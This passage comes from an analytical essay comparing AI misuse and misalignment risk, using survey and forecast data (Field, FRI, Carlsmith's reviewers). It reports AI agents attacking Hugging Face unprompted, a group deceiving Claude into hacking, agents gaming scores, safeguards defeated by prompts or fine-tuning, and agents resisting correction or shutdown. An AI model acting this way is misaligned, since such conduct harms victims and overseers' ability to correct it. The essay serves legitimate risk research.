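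He also thinks the usual categories hide differences that matter more to governments. People often discuss the risk that terrorists might use freely available AI to make biological weapons, which is a reason to restrict access. But states have built many of the worst biological weapons, and a state will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes it. Open access might help against that threat by giving more people the means of defence. Similarly, a misaligned system on a single server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that an army has deployed throughout its forces.

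Ngo proposes thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to gain power illegitimately. A coalition could be a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. The humans or the AIs might be in charge, or nobody might know which. He thinks the response can usually be the same in each case.

The two hacking incidents partly support him. GTG-1002's agents attacked because people told them to, while no human told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. In both cases, the victim's staff had to notice the intruder, shut it out and find out what it had taken, and they did not need to know whether a person had ordered the attack to do so.

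How to prevent the next attack depends on whether the cause was misuse or misalignment. *Risk Areas* separates the two because the adversary in misuse is the user, while in misalignment it is the AI. Shah and colleagues therefore try to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them, and misalignment by improving how developers train and supervise the model. Banning accounts was a sensible response to GTG-1002, but it would not stop a misaligned agent working for an honest customer. Making an agent more obedient might help with the misaligned agent, but it would make GTG-1002's work easier. Still, both of Shah and colleagues' strategies include monitoring and limits on access, so Ngo is right that much of the work overlaps.

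Some cases are hard to classify. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter considers somebody who tries to become a dictator with AI but fails to align it. The commenter would call the result an accident, since the person's intention made no difference to the outcome. The classification matters for ranking risks, because Ana and Carol could imagine the same ambitious general giving the same order but count the resulting catastrophe under different headings. Ngo, however, would say that the classification hardly matters.

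### Agents that obey the wrong people

The strongest reason to distinguish misuse from misalignment may be that reducing one risk can increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this a trade-off. They describe alignment as a match between an AI's goals and those of some group, such as its designers, its users or all of humanity. An agent perfectly aligned with five ministers would help them against everyone else. If it is powerful enough to take control of humanity when misaligned, it is also powerful enough to do so on the ministers' behalf.

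The meaning of "alignment" alone does not imply that an aligned agent could help a group exploit outsiders, because the group might include everyone whose interests matter morally. The risk of misuse also depends on whether the agent's goals change when people change what they want. For example, a president might tell an agent to protect an election and later, fearing defeat, tell it to cancel the vote. An agent with "dynamic" alignment would adopt the new goal, while one with only "static" alignment would keep protecting the election. The static agent is harder to misuse, but it would also resist correction if the first instruction had been a mistake.

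One method that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine is learning from feedback, which developers use to make models helpful, honest and harmless. People or another AI compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more common. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including someone planning a poisoning, so the training for harmlessness has to counteract this. But users keep finding prompts that defeat this protection, and a small amount of further training can remove it. The developers of one feedback method acknowledged that it could make "pernicious systems" easier to train.

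Another method, representation engineering, changes a model's internal activity directly. For example, researchers find the pattern that corresponds to honesty and strengthen it. They could also weaken it, or strengthen a tendency to seek power. This requires access to the model's inner workings, which normally only its developers have. But others could get access by stealing the model or by downloading it if its developer has published it, and a government could order the developers to make the changes.

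Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that an extremely capable agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed, whereas a tool has no such goal and would help anyone who got past its safeguards. They suggest that making very advanced AI less agentic could therefore reduce the risk from misalignment but raise the risk from misuse. If they are right, the tools Ben expects might be easier to misuse than well-designed agents would be, and k could be lower than the hacking cases imply.

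Present agents are a long way from this. Claude was trained not to do harmful work, but GTG-1002 still deceived it. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic found that two later models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, were more open to misuse in some tests where they operated a computer, and sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Customers may also dislike an assistant that resists instructions. Many safety researchers want AI to be "corrigible", meaning that people can correct its goals, but a thief who gained control of a corrigible agent could change its goals too.

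Alignment research can be worthwhile even if it increases the risk of misuse. If the research halved Ana's alignment credence to 0.4, her estimate for misalignment would fall from 10.3 to 5.1 per cent. The total danger would fall unless the research also raised her misuse estimate by more than about five percentage points. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not try to measure either effect. They call their conclusion speculative, and looked at only a few methods in a field that changes quickly.

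They also identify work that might avoid the trade-off. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone gives it unusual or deceptive inputs, which would block many attempts at misuse without giving anyone a new way to redirect the model. Rules can also help with both risks. Independent assessments before release, legal liability and less competitive pressure would make it harder to deploy a dangerous system. Publishing powerful models is a more difficult case. It lets more people study their safety and prevents a few organisations from holding all the power, but it also makes the models available to anyone who wants to misuse them.

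The argument gives Ana reason to choose a lower k than Carol, who expects agents to follow orders. In many of the futures Ana imagines, a would-be dictator's agents would escape his control, and she would count the result as misalignment. If she chose 3 instead of 6, her misuse estimate would be 6.1 per cent and misalignment would stay first. But unreliable agents can be useful to wrongdoers, since Claude gave GTG-1002 false results and the group still broke into several organisations.

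## What surveys and forecasts show about the source of disagreement

Ana, Ben, Carol and their numbers are imaginary. To find out whether real people disagree in the same way, a researcher could ask each person which risk they rank first, whether they expect powerful agents, and how hard agents would be to align if people built them. Existing studies cover parts of this, usually with different respondents, so readers have to combine the results themselves.

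### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience. The survey went to about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and roughly one in ten replied. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Field found that people's beliefs about AI tended to cluster into two views. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" thought that future systems would have no goals or drives of their own, that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" thought that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in advanced AI, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.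 People with the first view also tended to know less about alignment research and to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

Field concludes that some disagreements about safety come from different ideas of what AI is. The survey is weaker evidence that expectations about agency divide the experts than it first appears, because many respondents hold beliefs from both sets. Of those surveyed, 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated. Those shares add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Field's chart links any two answers with a correlation of 0.25 or more, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in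 the other (0.25² = 0.0625).

Comparing professional groups gives a better idea of what divides them. The table shows average ratings for five of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Gap between safety researchers and academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 0.5 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 0.4 |
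| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.6 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.3 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.7 |

Safety researchers and academics differed less over whether AI would have its own goals than over how far away AGI is or whether people could turn AI off. The gap on turning AI off was about three times as large as the gap on goals. The safety researchers' average on the tools statement was not far below 3, the neutral answer, so as a group they were hardly certain that AI would be agentic.

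However, the statements do not cleanly separate agency from control. Someone might doubt that people can always turn AI off because a capable agent would resist, or for a reason unrelated to agency, such as a hospital being unable to manage without the AI it depends on. The statement about tools refers to a system's "own" goals, so someone who expected powerful agents with assigned goals everywhere could still agree with it.

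The comparison also depends on very few safety researchers, apparently seven, since every average in their column is a whole number divided by seven (2.57 is 18/7 and 1.29 is 9/7). Most of them came from the fellowship programme through which Field carried out the survey. If two of the seven had agreed rather than disagreed that AIs would be tools, the gap on that statement would have disappeared. The gap over turning AI off is harder to attribute to chance, because an average of 9/7 means at least five of the seven strongly disagreed.

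Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Among respondents who knew about instrumental convergence, 29 per cent thought future AIs would be tools, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. The difference was again larger for control. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But people who already worry about AI may read more about it. Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts to read, and none of them changed respondents' opinions much.

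Field did not ask respondents to rank misuse against misalignment. In an optional comment, one respondent wrote that the most pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically, not "evil AI". Another wrote that language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. Either respondent could share Ben's position, but neither mentioned how hard an agent would be to align.

### What worries AI researchers most

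A much larger survey comes closer to asking for a ranking. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. The question was open-ended, and the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, as reported by Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent, followed by "misuse" at 9.9 per cent, misinformation at 8.8 per cent and the effect on jobs at 7.1 per cent. Alignment and control came to 4.0 per cent and existential risk to 3.4 per cent. Malicious use and misuse together were nearly three times as common as alignment and existential risk together.

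That ratio depends on what counts as misuse. The team used "malicious use" for intentional harm and "misuse" for incorrect or inappropriate use, which includes many honest mistakes. Malicious use alone is about 1.4 times as common as alignment and existential risk together. Karanam notes that few respondents said what kind of misuse they meant, so this division is also uncertain.

Worrying about an outcome is also different from estimating its risk. A researcher might see an AI takeover as the worst possible outcome and still worry more about losing their job next year. One respondent worried about how people use much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, rather than about a superintelligent system going rogue. That person might doubt that AI will be agentic, expect superintelligence to be a century away, or care most about harm that is already happening. Based on the survey, many more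 researchers probably worry about human use of AI than about misalignment, but the responses provide little evidence about why.

### Arguments on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed the reasons guests gave for their views on AI on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of long interviews, between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third combined the results. The models then sorted the premises into five kinds: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. For example, "companies will build superintelligence by 2040" is a forecast, while "a superintelligent system would resist being switched off" is a causal claim.

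The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different person. This produced 9,182 pairs, most of them between people who had never debated each other. The models classified the two conclusions as contradictory in 82 per cent of the pairs, and searched for the premises on which the arguments conflicted. A conflict counted as a root disagreement if it did not depend on another one. For example, if two guests disagree about whether AI will escape human control only because one expects sudden progress and the other gradual progress, the speed of progress is the root disagreement.

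On average, 40.1 per cent of the root disagreements in a pair were about causes, 25.7 per cent about forecasts, 19.0 per cent about current facts and 11.1 per cent about values, which leaves about 4 per cent for definitions. The share for definitions would probably have been larger if the guests had mostly been arguing about the word "agent". However, the models may have missed some disagreements about definitions, because speakers often leave their definitions unstated.

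These shares do not show how much of the disagreement concerns agency, because a claim about agency can be either a forecast ("companies will build agents") or a causal claim ("capable systems develop goals"). Some causal claims, such as "training will make agents obey", are about alignment instead.

Koçak and colleagues address the subject more directly by grouping arguments that rely on the same mechanism. They summarise the debate about existential risk as "emergence versus design". The most common pessimistic argument, which 12 guests made, was that a superintelligent system would pursue goals that left no place for humans. Ten guests replied that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Five argued that AI would lack dangerous drives because people design it.

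The argument from design is that people's urge to dominate comes from natural selection, not from intelligence. Evolution rewarded ancestors who competed for food, status and mates. AI did not evolve this way, so on this view it will have no inherent wish to survive or dominate, and therefore no motive to threaten anyone.

The argument is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to be power-hungry just because intelligent humans sometimes are. It is less convincing against instrumental convergence, since a delivery robot could avoid being switched off without fearing death, simply because it recognises that it cannot deliver the parcel once it is off. Developers also do not design a trained system the way an engineer designs a bridge. OpenAI, for example, found that its agents pursued passing scores by means that nobody had assigned.

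One pessimistic guest accepted the premise that AI need not inherit the instincts of evolved minds, but concluded that whether it had a drive for self-preservation would depend on its designers' choices, which they might get wrong. The argument from design is therefore partly about alignment. Someone who thinks AI will lack dangerous drives only because its developers can reliably choose its motives agrees with Carol.

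Eight guests made an argument closer to Ben's. They said that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so the danger comes from people who use them for surveillance, manipulation or war. Three more argued that an AI can be highly intelligent without being autonomous. Together with the argument from design, these arguments account for 17 chains of reasoning, compared with 87 optimistic conclusions in all. Doubts about agency therefore explain some of the guests' optimism, but probably no more than about a fifth of it.

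### Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy

Koçak and colleagues use two of the guests as their main example of a disagreement about existential risk. LeCun has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 per cent, while Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, has put it at 99 per cent.

In the models' summary of his interview, LeCun argues that catastrophic risks are exaggerated and that people can manage them by developing AI gradually. He expects that an AI used to manipulate the public will have to go through people's own AI assistants, which will be at least as capable and will block it like a spam filter. He also expects new discoveries to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage for long, and says people have found countermeasures to dangerous technologies throughout history.

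Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to contain no bugs for a hundred years or more while rewriting itself and dealing with malicious people. A company can recover from an ordinary hack and improve its defences, but humanity would get no second chance if it lost control of such a system.

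The comparison identifies three root disagreements: whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AI systems could make it possible to recover when a bad one fails, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that nobody survives. None of these is about whether AI will be an agent. LeCun's assistants, which act on their owners' behalf and resist other systems, sound fairly agentic. On this evidence he is closer to Carol than to Ben, though the evidence is a software-generated summary of an interview.

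### Eight weeks of discussion

Podcast guests do not have to listen to their opponents, so some of their disagreement could come from misunderstanding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* (2024) describes an attempt to remove that possibility. The institute recruited 11 experts concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting competitions.

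The two groups spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, making forecasts and talking to one another. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' estimate rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

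Doubts about whether powerful AI would arrive do not explain it either. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would surpass humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88 per cent. The institute identified four main sources of disagreement:

- how long AI will take to become far more capable than humans in every relevant area
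- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger.

Only the question about goals directly involves agency, and it does not distinguish whether people expect dangerous goals to be rare because there will be few agents, as Ben does, or because the agents will be well aligned, as Carol does. The two groups could therefore have disagreed strongly about how common such goals would be without disagreeing about how many agents there would be.

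The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. The concerned group's best questions tended to be about alignment, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. This is roughly what one would expect if the sceptics still doubted that AI would behave like an agent in the relevant sense. They generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would affect their views. The Hugging Face attack, three years later, was a similar demonstration.

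One of the best questions for bringing the groups closer together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups.

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. They considered a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population and widespread misery. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of at least one, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Much of their disagreement about this century may therefore be about how soon AI will gain that influence. Someone who expects AI to take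 over gradually in 400 years' time may still expect it to be an agent rather than a tool.

### Dividing the gap between two estimates

Carlsmith's six premises make it possible to measure how much of a disagreement comes from each belief, because different people have given their own credences for the same steps. Each person's estimate is a product, so the ratio between two people's estimates equals the ratios of their separate credences multiplied together. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition:

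log(estimate 1 / estimate 2) = the sum, over all premises, of log(credence 1 / credence 2)

Suppose one person's credences are 0.9 for incentives and 0.8 for alignment difficulty, and another's are 0.6 and 0.2. Their credences differ by a factor of 1.5 on incentives and 4 on alignment difficulty, which makes a factor of six on the two premises together. The natural logarithms of 1.5 and 4 are about 0.41 and 1.39, so agency accounts for about 23 per cent of the gap and alignment for about 77 per cent. Agency's one-third share of the gap between Ana and Dan was calculated the same way.

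Open Philanthropy asked 12 people to review Carlsmith's report, and nine gave a figure for every premise. One of the nine, the philosopher David Thorstad, arrived at an overall probability of 0.00002 per cent, low enough to dominate any average. The other eight divide into a higher group (Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Ben Levinstein and Neel Nanda) and a lower group (Christian Tarsney, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel and an anonymous software engineer). The table gives each group's geometric mean, an average suited to numbers that are multiplied together.

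| Premise | Four highest | Four lowest | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 70% | 44% | 17% |
| Incentives | 72% | 71% | less than 1% |
| Alignment | 71% | 39% | 21% |
| Damage | 80% | 34% | 31% |
| Disempowerment | 70% | 41% | 19% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 68% | 12% |
| All six multiplied | 19% | 1.1% | 100% |

The higher group's risk estimate is about 17 times the lower group's, yet the two groups give almost identical probabilities for incentives. They disagree more about alignment, and still more about what would happen after that. The largest share of the disagreement is over whether deployed systems would do a trillion dollars of damage before people corrected the problem.

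Averages hide some disagreements between individuals. Lifland's figures give a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe and Nanda's give 9 per cent. Their credences in the alignment difficulty premise are close, at 75 and 70 per cent, but Lifland gave the incentives premise 90 per cent and Nanda gave it 50. That difference accounts for about half of the gap between their estimates, more than any other premise. Their disagreement is a milder version of the one between Ana and Ben.

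Thorstad gave incentives a probability of 20 per cent, the lowest of any reviewer, but he put alignment difficulty at 0.1 per cent and disempowerment at 0.5 per cent. Incentives therefore account for about 11 per cent of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's, alignment difficulty for 48 per cent and disempowerment for 35 per cent.

### The superforecasters' figures

A separate group of superforecasters assessed the same premises for the forecasting company Good Judgment. Carlsmith (2023) reports their final medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

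| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% | −6% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | −4% |
| Alignment | 40% | 58% | −12% |
| Damage | 65% | 25% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 27% |

The negative shares are for premises on which the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith, which narrowed the gap. Their credences for the first three premises multiply to 42 per cent, double Carlsmith's 21 per cent. So they thought it more likely than he did that people would have strong reasons to build agents and would find them hard to align. But their medians for all the premises multiply to about 0.2 per cent, because they expected people to limit the damage. When asked for the overall chance, they gave 1 per cent, compared with his 5 per cent.

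Discussion seems to have moved the group further in this direction. Before the superforecasters worked together, their medians were 85 per cent for incentives, 50 per cent for alignment and 13.5 per cent for disempowerment. After they had challenged each other's views, the medians were 90, 58 and 5 per cent. More superforecasters joined between the two rounds, so not all of the change came from people changing their minds.

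Part of the gap may reflect a disagreement about ethics rather than forecasting. The superforecasters thought there was only a 40 per cent chance that permanent human disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe. Disagreement on this question, which Carlsmith regards as largely ethical, accounts for more than a quarter of the gap.

Two features of Carlsmith's premises could make agency look less important than it is. First, his definition of an agent is broad, so the incentives premise is easy to accept. Garfinkel's review, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, accepts that a fully automated corporation might count as planning, and he gave 80 per cent for incentives. Second, doubts that are partly about agency can lower the credence for alignment difficulty instead. Garfinkel doubted instrumental convergence as Carlsmith had stated it and was wary of relying on the idea that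 systems have "objectives". In the calculation, these doubts would mostly lower his credence for alignment difficulty, which was 15 per cent.

If doubts of this kind accounted for the whole difference over alignment between the higher and lower groups of reviewers, agency would explain about a fifth of the overall gap between the two groups. It could explain more only if such doubts also lowered the later credences, for example because someone thought AI systems would pursue power too inconsistently to keep it. Counting the alignment figure under agency would not raise agency's share for the superforecasters, because they rated alignment as harder than Carlsmith did.

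### Who holds each combination

The same credences show how many people share the beliefs of Ana, Ben and Carol. Eleven reviewers and 20 superforecasters gave usable figures for both incentives and alignment. The superforecasters' individual figures date from September 2022, before they worked as a group. The table counts a credence of at least 50 per cent in a premise as accepting it.

| | Alignment at least 50% | Alignment below 50% |
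|---|---|---|
| **Incentives at least 50%** | 18, including Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland | 10, including Garfinkel, Aschenbrenner and the philosopher David Wallace |
| **Incentives below 50%** | None | 3, including Thorstad |

No reviewer or superforecaster in the table combines a low credence for incentives with a high one for alignment, as Ben does. Nanda and the anonymous engineer come closest, with exactly 50 per cent each for incentives and 70 and 80 per cent respectively for alignment. A slightly stricter cut-off for what counts as a high credence would group them with Ben. But Ben's credence for incentives is 10 per cent, and nobody else in the table went below 20.

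Across the 31 people, credences for incentives and alignment are only weakly correlated, at about 0.33, or about 0.2 without Thorstad. The correlation should be much higher if nearly everyone's answers to both questions came from a single view of intelligence, as Soares's argument might suggest. Many people agree that agents would be useful but disagree about whether they would be hard to align, which makes Carol's position look common.

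Public figures who have not given credences are harder to place. Yampolskiy belongs with Ana, and so does Bengio, who fears the agents that companies are building. LeCun probably belongs near Carol. Drexler also expects agents, but his ranking depends on his belief that people can contain them, which neither axis of the table measures. Narayanan and Kapoor sound like Ben when they agree that alignment is unsolved, but they doubt loss of control more than agency.

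Karnofsky's position in 2012 is still the best match, although he did not directly rank misuse above misalignment. None of the people named here clearly holds Ben's combination of beliefs today.

Such people are not necessarily rare. Somebody who expects few agents has little reason to form an opinion about how to align them, or to spend days reviewing a report on the subject. Open Philanthropy chose reviewers it thought worth asking about AI risk, which probably left out many people who had never found the topic interesting. The most likely examples of such people are the eight podcast guests who said the danger comes from human misuse because AI has no will of its own. They share Ben's expectation about agents and roughly his ranking. An interviewer could check whether they share his other belief by asking how confident they would be that a company could control a powerful agent if it built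 one.
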